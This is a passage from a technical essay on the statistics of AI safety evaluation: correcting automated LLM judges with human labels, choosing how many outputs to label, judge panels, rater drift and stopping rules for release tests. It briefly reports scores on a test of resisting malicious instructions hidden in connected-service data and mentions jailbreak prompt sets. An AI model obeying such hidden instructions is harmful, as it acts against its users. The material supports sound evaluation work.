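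The stepwise method would be harder to use for policy violations. Every answer has a length, so the search can move gradually from long answers to longer ones. But a human label is only yes or no, and a refusal of a dangerous request may not show how close the model came to complying.

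## Combining human labels with automated judges

An automated judge's verdicts can be used in the estimate itself, whereas weighted sampling uses a classifier only to choose which outputs people label. If the judge is right 99.5% of the time, a developer could get the precision of 10,000 human labels for about $15,000 instead of $50,000, but the simplest version of the method saves nothing if the judge is right 98% of the time.

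### Precise but wrong

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs break the policy and an automated judge gives the wrong verdict on 0.5% of outputs. At one cent per rating, the judge could rate 100,000 outputs for $1,000, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. But if all of its mistakes are missed violations, the measured rate would be about 1.5%, and if they are all false alarms, about 2.5%. In either case, the 95% interval would almost certainly exclude the true rate, and rating more outputs would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

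Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of outputs can misstate a model's violation rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The judge may underestimate one model's rate and overestimate another's, so its ranking of the two is only guaranteed to be right if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). For a judge with 99.5% agreement, that is one percentage point, the difference between violation rates of 2% and 1%.

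Evaluators usually compare the judge with people on a small set of outputs, then use the judge alone if the agreement looks high enough. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human labels after one use, and that few studies justify the size of the set. To address the second problem, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, derive a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure agreement. Their methods for choosing the outputs also made the measurement up to 41% more precise than random selection. But measuring agreement precisely doesn't remove the judge's bias.

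### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The remedy is to keep the human labels in the estimate. Write H for the human label of an output and G for the judge's rating, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The judge rates all N outputs, and people label n of them, chosen at random. The estimated violation rate is

θ̂ = (average of G over all N outputs) + (average of H − G over the n labelled outputs)

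For example, suppose the judge flags 1.6% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 3,000 from the full 100,000, human evaluators find violations in 2.1% and the judge flags 1.7%. The judge's rate is 0.4 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 outputs is 1.6% + 0.4% = 2.0%.

A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the average difference between its labels and the human labels in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the judge's bias. The method has been called prediction-powered inference since 2023.

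To see how precise it is, suppose each output goes to a person with probability p. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, write the contribution of one output as

Δ = G + (H − G) × ξ/p

where ξ is 1 if a person labels the output and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p is the familiar sampling weight. The average of Δ² is E[G²] + 2E[G(H − G)] + E[(H − G)²]/p. Since G² + 2G(H − G) equals H² − (H − G)², the variance of Δ comes to

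Var(H) + MSE × (1/p − 1)

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the human label and the judge's rating. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is the share of outputs on which they disagree. The first term is the variance if people labelled every output, and the second is the variance added by labelling only a share p. The second term is small if the judge is rarely wrong.

The idea predates language-model judges, as statisticians have long used control variates in simulation studies. To estimate the average of a quantity that is laborious to measure, they measure how it differs from a correlated, easily measured quantity whose average they already know. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied this method to systems that summarise news articles and answer questions. For the easily measured quantity, they used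 automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

The researchers collected 10,000 human judgments to test the method and found that it cut costs by only 7% to 13%. One reason was that the automatic scores were poor. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgments of individual answers was 0.31. The other reason was disagreement between people. If γ is the variance between raters of the same output divided by the variance between outputs, and ρ is the correlation of the automatic score with the average human judgment, then the method reduces the number of human judgments by a factor of

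(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

In most of the tasks, γ, the ratio of the variance between annotators to the variance in quality between outputs, was close to 1, so even a perfect automatic score would only have halved the number of human judgments needed. Asking people to correct the summaries instead of scoring them reduced γ by about two thirds, but raised the cost per summary from $0.15 to $0.40.

Disagreement between people is a serious problem for safety labels too. The raters in the earlier example catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of safe outputs, and the true violation rate is 1%. With one rating per labelled output, even a judge that was always right could reduce the number of human ratings by at most 22%, because the raters' mistakes would still produce disagreements with the judge. Worse, the correction would move the estimate from the judge's correct 1% to the raters' 2.8%.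 The method treats human labels as the truth, so the outputs used for the correction should be labelled carefully, with more than one rating where the first rater flags a violation or disagrees with the judge.

### What share of outputs to label

Let c_h be the cost of a human label and c_g the cost of a judge's rating. A budget B pays for B/(c_h p + c_g) outputs, so the variance of the estimate is proportional to

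(c_h p + c_g) × [Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p]

After multiplying this out, only two terms depend on p. One is c_h p (Var(H) − MSE), which grows with p, and the other is c_g MSE/p, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for p gives the cost-optimal share to label:

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)]

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that adding an automated judge to human labeling saves money as long as the judge's mean squared error is below Var(H) × c_h/(c_h + c_g), where Var(H) is the variance of the human labels, c_h is the cost of a human label, and c_g is the cost of a judge label. If the error is larger, people should label every output without the judge.

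With the prices from Saha and colleagues, $5 for a human label and $0.01 for a judge's rating, the cost ratio is 0.002. At a violation rate of 2%, Var(H) is 0.0196. If the judge is wrong on 0.5% of outputs, then

p = √(0.002 × 0.005/0.0146) = 2.6%

Matching the precision of 10,000 human labels would require the judge to rate about 105,000 outputs and people to label about 2,750 of them. This would cost $14,800, about 30% of the human-only cost. A free judge would lower that only to 26%, because nearly all of the cost is for human labels.

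The table repeats the calculation for other judges. Each row gives the same precision, a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points.

| Judge's error rate | Share to label | Outputs the judge rates | Human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 59,000 | 610 | $3,600 |
| 0.5% | 2.6% | 105,000 | 2,750 | $14,800 |
| 1.0% | 4.6% | 117,000 | 5,300 | $27,800 |
| 1.5% | 8.1% | 97,000 | 7,800 | $40,200 |
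| 2.0% | 100% | none | 10,000 | $50,000 |

The first row is too optimistic. Among 610 labelled outputs, a judge with an error rate of 0.1% would make 0.6 mistakes on average, and more than half of samples of that size would contain none. By the rule of three, 610 outputs without a disagreement show only that the judge's error rate is below about 0.5%. Even in the second row, the correction depends on about 14 disagreements. A developer that wants a trustworthy interval may need to label more outputs than the formula recommends.

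The saving also requires many more outputs. Replayed conversations can supply 105,000, but a set of hand-written challenging prompts usually can't. Running each prompt ten times would bring back the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. If the developer had only 10,000 independent outputs and people labelled 2,750 of them, the margin of error would be about 0.36 points, which is still much better than the 0.52 points the same labels would give without the judge.

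### Three judges that are 98% accurate

In the last row of the table, the saving vanishes although the judge is right on 98% of outputs, because its error of 0.02 is larger than the variance of the human labels, 0.0196. A program that called every output safe would also be right 98% of the time, without giving the evaluators any information.

When violations are rare, Var(H) is almost equal to the violation rate. The simple correction therefore saves money only if the judge's error rate is below the violation rate. In OpenAI's traffic data, the automated judge flagged 39 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers for hate. If that is close to the true rate, a judge would have to disagree with people on fewer than 39 answers in 100,000 to save any human labels.

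A judge that fails this test may still be useful. The simple correction gives the judge's rating full weight, and evaluators can multiply it by a weight λ instead:

θ̂ = λ × (average of G over all outputs) + (average of H − λG over the labelled outputs)

This estimate is also unbiased for any fixed λ. At λ = 0 it uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the simple correction. If judge ratings are plentiful, the best λ is Cov(H, G)/Var(G), which makes the variance 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge ratings. When violations are rare, the best λ is close to the share of the judge's flags that are real violations.

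How much the weight recovers depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. The three judges below are all 98% accurate, and every 10,000 outputs contain 200 violations. The costs assume the same prices as before and the best share of outputs to label.

| Judge | Violations caught, of 200 | False alarms | Best weight | Cost, compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | none | 100% |
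| Misses as many as it wrongly flags | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Catches every violation | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 56% |

A judge that flags too much is more useful than one that misses violations, even if both are equally accurate. If people will correct a judge's results, developers should probably write instructions that make it somewhat too strict.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these estimates with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They prove that in large samples the simple correction always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels the best-weighted version has the lowest possible variance.

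Their formulas show how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true violation rate is 1%, and the evaluators have 10,000 judge ratings and 600 random human labels. The margin of error would be roughly 1.5 percentage points with Rogan–Gladen and 1.2 with the simple correction. Using only the 600 human labels would give 0.8 points, which is better than either of these unweighted corrections, and using the best weight would give 0.7.

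In practice, evaluators have to estimate the weight from the same labels. Chaganty and colleagues show that this adds a small bias, which shrinks faster than the sampling error as the number of labels grows. But if 600 outputs contain only six violations, the estimated weight could be far from the best one, so a weight from an earlier evaluation may be safer.

### Sending uncertain outputs to people

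So far, every output has had the same chance of being labelled by a person. Active labelling gives a higher chance to outputs that the judge is more likely to get wrong. For example, a judge may be almost certain to be right about a soup recipe but little better than random guessing on a story about a bomb maker. Sampling weights correct for the unequal chances of selection, as in stratified sampling.

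Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best probability of sending each output x to a human labeler. This probability should be proportional to √u(x), where u(x) is the judge's expected squared error on x, up to a threshold above which every output should get a human label. If the judge gives accurate probabilities, and g is its probability that x is a violation, then u(x) is g(1 − g), which is largest at g = 0.5.

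The rule also works with a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. For the 98% accurate judge with equal numbers of missed violations and false flags, half of the flags are wrong, but only about 1% of the "safe" verdicts are. The best plan has people label every flagged output and 15% of the others, for about 66% of the human-only cost, compared with 80% for random labelling with the best weight. For the 99.5% accurate judge with evenly split mistakes, the best plan labels 13% of flagged outputs and 1.9% of the rest, which lowers the cost from 30% to about 20% of the human-only figure. With yes-or-no verdicts, active labelling means sampling two strata, flagged and unflagged outputs, at different rates.

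These figures assume that the evaluators know the judge's error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues used several collections of existing ratings to test what happens when evaluators have to estimate those rates. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The cheap judge was a small model, Gemma-3 4B. The expensive rater was also automated, a majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so this test shows that the statistics work but provides little evidence about human labels.

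The researchers first took the settings for the labelling rule from comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, active labelling needed about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. When the data included only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%.

They then tested the method without earlier data, using the expensive rater's labels for the first 200 examples to set the rule for the rest. The method still improved on the expensive rater alone, but by less. This test also included a set of answers that humans had labelled for whether they were correct and supported by their sources. On that set, active labelling was only slightly better than random labelling, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty hardly varied. A rule based on the judge's actual errors would often have done much better than either.

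This cold-start problem is harder in safety work. A judge with a 0.5% error rate will mislabel one of 200 outputs on average, and in 37% of such samples it will mislabel none. The formula would then give zero as the number of human labels needed. At a violation rate of 2%, the 200 outputs would include only about four violations. A developer could start with labels from an earlier version of the model, much as the researchers did in their first test, or pay for a much larger pilot.

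The main danger is an overconfident judge, because subtle violations that it confidently rates as safe get extreme weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the variance rises most when the sampling rule underestimates the error on outputs that the judge often gets wrong. Giving every output a minimum chance of human labelling limits this effect, as it did for weighted samples. Having humans label a random sample, at the best fixed share of outputs, is less efficient in theory, but it beat human-only labelling in all their experiments and needs only two estimates, the judge's error rate and the violation rate.

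Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend the method to sites like Chatbot Arena, which use earlier votes to decide which two models to compare next. They give the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, and prove that in large samples the resulting ranking is at least as precise as one based on human votes alone. In synthetic tests the method cut costs by up to 53%. They also prove that, with an imperfect judge, some comparisons must always be chosen at random. If a developer let its judge alone decide which outputs people see, it could not detect the judge's confident mistakes.

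### Planning for a given power

Kim calculates how many human labels an evaluation needs to reach a given statistical power under a two-stage design, in which an automated judge rates N outputs and people label a random n of them.

The first step is to calculate n*, the number of labels that the evaluation would need if people labelled everything. The second is to estimate ρ², the squared correlation between human labels and the best prediction of them from the judge's ratings. The two-stage design has the same power if

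1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

which gives

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

For example, if n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, people need to label 65 outputs when the judge rates 2,000, and 93 when it rates 400. The number of human labels, n, cannot fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many outputs the judge rates.

The earlier comparison between violation rates of 2% and 1.5% needed about 10,800 human labels per version for 80% power, at a cost of $54,000 per version. Adding 100,000 ratings per version from the 99.5% accurate judge, whose ρ² is about 0.76 if its mistakes are evenly split, would reduce this to about 2,800 human labels and a total cost of about $15,000. With the 98% accurate judge, whose ρ² is 0.24, each version would still need about 8,400 human labels and cost $43,000 in total.

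The result is sensitive to the guess at ρ². If evaluators assume ρ² is 0.7 and label 65 of 2,000 outputs, but the true value is 0.5, the evaluation will have the power of 126 human labels instead of 200. Estimating ρ² takes a pilot with a fair number of violations, which means thousands of random outputs if 2% of outputs are violations. Evaluators can use labels from the previous version instead.

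Judges are also more reliable on some questions than on others, so it makes sense to send more outputs to people where the judge is weak. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the aspect they rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Kim's examples, varying the share of outputs sent to people had a modest benefit. It required at most 12.9% fewer human labels than using a single rate, and barely 2% fewer when the two values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3. Kim's calculation assumes that human ratings vary equally in every group. That variation differs a lot between flagged and unflagged outputs, which is why treating them differently saved more labels in the examples of active labelling.

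### How much a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining random human labels with a judge's yes-or-no ratings can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the labels and the ratings. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels, even if its ratings are free and unlimited.

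In a safety evaluation, the model's success rate is its share of safe outputs. A model with a 2% violation rate has a 98% success rate, so a judge with 98% agreement can save at most half of the labels. The judge in the earlier table that catches every violation comes very close to this limit, with a ρ² of 0.49. A safer model requires a better judge for the same saving. If the violation rate were 0.1%, a judge would need more than 99.9% agreement to save over half of the labels.

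The limit is looser for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of eight instead of two. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the limit matters less where judging is easier than the task. Judging may well be easier in safety evaluation, since recognising working instructions for a weapon could be easier than reliably refusing every disguised request for them. But the limit depends only on the two error rates, so even when judging is easier, the judge still has to make fewer mistakes than the model commits violations.

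High agreement between an automated judge and people does not guarantee that the judge will save any human labels. If people flag 2% of outputs, a judge that flags 2% at random will agree with them on about 96% of outputs and have the right overall rate. It would still save no human labels, because evaluators would have to measure the rate themselves to know that the judge's rate was right.

In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was almost always below a factor of two. The exception was a strong model judging a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge.

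*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

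A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, correctly and would have reduced the number of labels needed by about 30%. Some judges accepted most answers, which makes a judge look accurate when most answers are correct.

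This result somewhat understates how useful judges can be. Choi and colleagues correct for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, as Rogan and Gladen did, and that method can be worse than ignoring the judge. In a large sample, an estimate that gave the judge's labels the best weight would do at least as well as human labels alone. But the comparison also favours judges by assuming that evaluators can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label without paying to find them. The benchmarks also test knowledge, and a judge that can't answer a question can hardly grade answers to it. Nobody has published a comparable test with human safety labels and a violation rate of around 2%, where these limits matter most.

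### Panels of judges and repeated queries

If one judge isn't accurate enough, a developer might use several and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this approach by asking 32 language models to say how two statements relate, using three sets of short texts. Many people had labelled each item, so the researchers could compare the panel with the full spread of human labels.

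The 32 judges were often wrong on the same items, so together they were worth only about two independent votes. The design effect for repeated outputs gives the same result if the correlation between judges' mistakes is a little under 0.5. The panel matched the distribution of human labels as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Adding any number of similar judges would raise that to at most 4.0 people.

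The researchers also tried a different panel on 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, a task closer to safety evaluation. That panel was worth 2.8 people by a more generous measure, which counts how varied the judges' errors are, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 on the other three tasks.

Choosing judges for variety helps a little. The strongest judges were often redundant, and in panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of them with weaker judges that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

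A panel can still be the cheap rater in prediction-powered inference. Evaluators treat its combined verdict as a single rating G and use the human labels to correct any bias the judges share. Active labelling can miss shared errors if evaluators measure uncertainty by how much the judges disagree. An output that all 32 judges get wrong in the same way will look like an easy case, so evaluators will rarely send it to a person.

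Evaluators can also query one judge several times, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same output. Saha and colleagues propose allocating queries to each output in proportion to the variance of its verdicts. In their experiments, this took about half as many queries as the alternatives to keep the largest error on any single output below a given level. This is useful for scoring individual outputs, but for estimating an average violation rate, one query on each of many outputs is usually better, for the same reason that one human rating per output is. Repeated queries also reduce only the random part of the judge's error, so they don't correct a judge that consistently misapplies the policy.

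### When the evaluated model changes

A judge's error rate on one model's outputs may not apply to another's. Suppose the old version of a model has a violation rate of 2%, and its violations are blatant enough that the judge catches 90% of them. The new version has a rate of 2.5%, but its violations are subtler and the judge catches only half. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate falls from 1.8% to 1.25% even though the true rate has risen. Adding the old version's correction of 0.2 points brings the new estimate to 1.45%, still far below the true 2.5%.

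Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example from tests with right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge grades several models that correctly answer every question it gets right and some that it gets wrong. It will rank them in exactly the reverse order, because it marks them wrong whenever they correctly answer a question it missed. The effect was milder in real data but still serious. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, badly misordered the ten best models when the researchers used its answers as the key. Chaganty and colleagues had already found that the correlation between automatic scores and human judgments varied considerably between systems.

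Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, evaluators have to estimate the judge's bias again for every model. When a model is updated, evaluators can still use labels from the old version to choose what share of the new outputs to label, how much weight to give the judge, and how likely each kind of output is to go to a person. Old labels are good enough for these choices because a bad choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. To estimate the average difference between human and judge, evaluators need fresh labels on the new version's outputs.

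## Spending one budget across successive model versions

A human label applies to one output, so every new version of a model needs new labels. Versions can follow each other quickly. Google DeepMind published the model card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) in July and the one for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in August, and its *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3.8 Flash card to 2 September. A $50,000 human evaluation of each would have cost $150,000 in about two months. A developer can spend less on each version, mainly by reusing its prompts and by keeping human raters for versions it might release.

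### What carries over

Once a person has labeled a photograph as showing a cat, evaluators can use that label to score any number of later versions of an image classifier. With a chatbot, raters label the answers, and each version writes new answers, so only the prompts, written policy, rater training and test questions carry over. The old labels still describe the old version and can serve as a baseline for comparison if the raters' standard has not changed.

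Even a fully reusable test set wears out. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labelled examples a developer needs to measure a classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. The answer is about 46,000 for one version. For 32 successive versions it is about 63,000 if the developers never see the results, and 157,000 if they learn after each test whether the version passed. All three figures come from

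n = [ln M + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin, δ is the permitted chance of an error, and M is the number of versions the test must guard against. With hidden results, M is 32. With visible results, developers can design each version in the light of the earlier ones, and 32 pass-or-fail results have 2³² possible histories, each of which could lead to a different model.

Renggli and colleagues' system counts how often developers have used a test set and raises an alarm when they need a new one. It then releases the old set to them for development. The researchers considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Labeling 30,000 chat answers at 2.5 minutes each would take 1,250 hours.

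### Prompts that wear out

A set of challenging prompts loses its value when models stop failing on it. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in data from connected services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 0.971, GPT-5.4 0.998 and GPT-5.5 1.000. OpenAI had retired the test by the time of GPT-6 Astra. It had done much the same with its standard set of requests for disallowed content, which, it wrote in its GPT-5 card, "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes.

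The usual replacement is a set of prompts on which current models fail, and this makes the next version look better than it is. Suppose the old model gives a violating answer to each of 1,000 prompts half the time, and the developer keeps the roughly 500 prompts it failed on the first try. If the same model answers those prompts again, it will fail on only about half of them, so its violation rate appears to fall from 100% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore discard the answers they used to choose the prompts and run the old version again alongside the new one. The prompts will still target the old version's weaknesses, though. OpenAI says that the low refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its newest jailbreak set are to be expected, since the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

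Prompts can also leak into training. If developers fix a failure by training on the prompt that revealed it, the score improves even if the model fails as often as before on similar requests. To guard against this, OpenAI generated half of its jailbreak prompts with an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. A developer could also write some new prompts for each release. If the violation rate is much lower on the reused prompts than on new ones of the same kind, the reused ones have probably leaked.

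Replacing prompts prevents direct comparison with earlier results. The rate of unsafe text answers fell by 1.35 percentage points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash and rose by 1.17 points from 3.6 to 3.7. Adding the two changes would be wrong, because Google DeepMind improves its tests between cards and warns that the results are not directly comparable. Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new forms of attack. Such updates are reasonable, but they frustrate outside readers. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi complains that many measurements are incompatible with those in past system cards.

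The same problem can affect simulated traffic. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts against what happened. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated GPT-5.5 again with the new software and compared the two simulations. This costs little with automated judges. The equivalent with human raters is to have them rate the old version's outputs again.

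### Raters who change their standards

Raters may apply the same policy differently a month later. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the first batch had been responses from an old version of a chatbot and the second responses from a new version, the violation rate would have appeared to nearly double.

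Hidden repeats did little to reveal the shift. Among the 80 passages this annotator saw twice, they changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it, which could easily be chance. The study's main protection was its random ordering, which makes drift affect every group of passages about equally.

Accuracy can also drift within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images. One of them improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and then declined, despite passing eight of ten attention checks. The researchers picked this worker as an example of drift, so the case isn't evidence of how common drift is. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021) found no systematic change over time in the average performance of 37 raters.

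Evaluators can remedy this by mixing a random sample of old outputs with the new ones, so that the same people rate both in the same weeks without knowing which is which. They can then correct the old rate by adding the average change from the old label to the new one in the re-rated sample, just as they would correct an automated judge's rate.

Suppose the developer has 4,000 old labels with a violation rate of 2%, and re-rates 1,000 of those outputs for $5,000. If 1% of the labels change, the margin of error for the old version is about 0.7 percentage points. Using only the 1,000 new labels would give 0.9 points. Re-rating all 4,000 outputs would give 0.4 points but cost $20,000.

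Changing the policy has the same effect as changing the raters, except that the developer knows when the change happened and which categories it affects. Merging two categories is easy, because an output that broke either rule breaks the merged one. If the developer splits a category or moves its boundary, people have to reread the old outputs.

### Evaluating in stages

A developer may produce dozens of candidate versions before choosing one. Full human evaluations of 20 candidates would cost $1 million at $50,000 each. An automated judge could rate 10,000 outputs from each candidate for $2,000 in total, and those ratings would be enough to reject the clearly bad candidates.

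However, the best automated score usually makes a candidate look safer than it is. If 20 equally safe candidates have a true violation rate of 2% and each answers its own 10,000 prompts, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 1.74% on average. Choosing by the judge's verdicts also favours candidates whose violations the judge misses. The human evaluation of the chosen candidate should therefore use prompts that were not used to choose it.

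Before that evaluation, a pilot of a few hundred human ratings can provide the inputs to the earlier formulas: a rough violation rate, the time per rating, and how often two raters disagree. If the violation rate in the pilot is far above what the developer would accept, the developer can send the candidate back for more training without paying for the full evaluation.

Google DeepMind follows a similar order, with automated tests first, then staff review of flagged outputs, then manual red teaming. The staff review can't find violations that the automated tests missed, so the company depends on the red teamers to find them.

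### Stopping early

A fixed sample wastes observations when the answer is obvious halfway through. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that checks the results after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

Suppose a developer would release a version with a violation rate of 1% but not one with 2%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either case. After each output, the evaluators update a score, the logarithm of how many times more probable the labels are at a rate of 2% than at 1%. Each violation adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693, and each clean output subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102. The evaluators stop and conclude that the rate is 2% when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, or 1% when it reaches −2.94. If about the first 290 outputs were all clean, the version could be released. After 1,000 outputs, the evaluators would continue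 only if they had found between 11 and 18 violations.

If the true rate is 1%, the score falls by 0.00312 per output on average. It ends near −2.94 in 95% of evaluations and near 2.94 in the rest, for an average of −2.65. The test therefore takes about 2.65/0.00312 = 850 outputs on average. If the true rate is 2%, the score rises by 0.00391 per output on average and the test takes about 680 outputs. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 1,550. The real averages are slightly higher than these estimates from Wald's formula, because the score usually overshoots the limit.

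The test saves fewer outputs when the true rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of about 1.4%, it takes around 1,230 outputs on average, and some runs take many more than the fixed sample, so evaluators should set a maximum in advance.

How much stopping early saves depends on who rates the outputs. Twenty generalists can rate nearly 2,000 short answers in a day, so they would finish the fixed sample before anyone had looked at the results. Thirty clinicians working five hours a week each would need about four weeks to rate 1,550 long conversations, at a cost of around $43,000. Stopping after 850 would save nearly two weeks and $20,000.

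Stopping early is valid only if the statistical test accounts for it. A common mistake is to compute an ordinary 95% interval every few days and stop when it excludes "no difference". Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 19%, a smaller increase than ten separate tests would cause, because the checks share most of their data. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

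Group sequential tests, which are common in clinical trials, fix this by raising the threshold. The table uses Pocock's 1977 method, which sets the same threshold at every look. The last column applies it to the earlier comparison of 2% with 1.5%, at 80% power.

| Planned looks | False alarms with the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors | Threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% | Maximum outputs per version |
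|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 | 13,300 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 | 14,100 |

The evaluation will often stop well before the maximum sample size if the new version is clearly worse, but if the versions are equally safe, it will usually run to the end and cost more than a fixed sample. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at early looks and adds only about 4% to the maximum sample size for ten looks, so it may suit a developer that expects no regression. A rule for stopping when a regression has become unlikely would also help.

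In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results for 206 models that process images and text. Checking whether one model beat another by at least two points took 63% of the full test on average. When two models differed by more than two points, stopping at the first significant result usually saved at least 60% of the examples, but pairs closer than 1.2 points typically needed all of them. The sequential method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This comparison favors the sequential method, which could use up to 14,400 examples when needed. The scores were automated, and Arviv and colleagues propose the method for human annotation but did not test it there.

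Evaluators can check results without planning when to do so if they use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The simplest kind, described in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes. After 10,000 outputs, its margin is 3.4 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a violation rate of 2%. The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points. Both use a bound that allows for rates near 50%, where labels vary most.

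A confidence sequence that uses the low variance of rare violations has a much smaller margin. If evaluators tune it for 10,000 outputs, its margin at that point is about 0.42 points, which is still wider than the 0.27 of an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary margin would take about 2.4 times as many outputs, which is a large increase for the freedom to stop at any moment. Five or ten planned looks at the data are usually enough for a release.

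Confidence sequences can also use automated scores and earlier models' results. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one sequence for a cheap automated score and another for its human correction, then adds them. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to predict how a new model will do on each question and to choose which question to ask next. Bad predictions widen the intervals but don't invalidate them. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than the adaptive rules, so a developer should probably try random order first.

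Whatever stopping rule the evaluators use, the measured rate will be somewhat exaggerated, because an evaluation is more likely to stop when chance has made the result look extreme. They also need to send outputs to raters in random order, or an early batch of easy prompts could end the evaluation too soon.

### When another thousand labels are worth buying

More labels are worth buying only if they could change the developer's decision. Suppose the developer will release a version only if its measured violation rate is below 3%, and raters have found 80 violations in 4,000 outputs, or 2%. The rate would reach 3% only if another 1,000 labels included 70 violations, and about 20 are likely. The decision is therefore settled, although a larger sample would still narrow the interval. If the raters had instead found 116 violations, or 2.9%, another 34 would be enough to reach the limit, which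 has about a 22% chance of happening.

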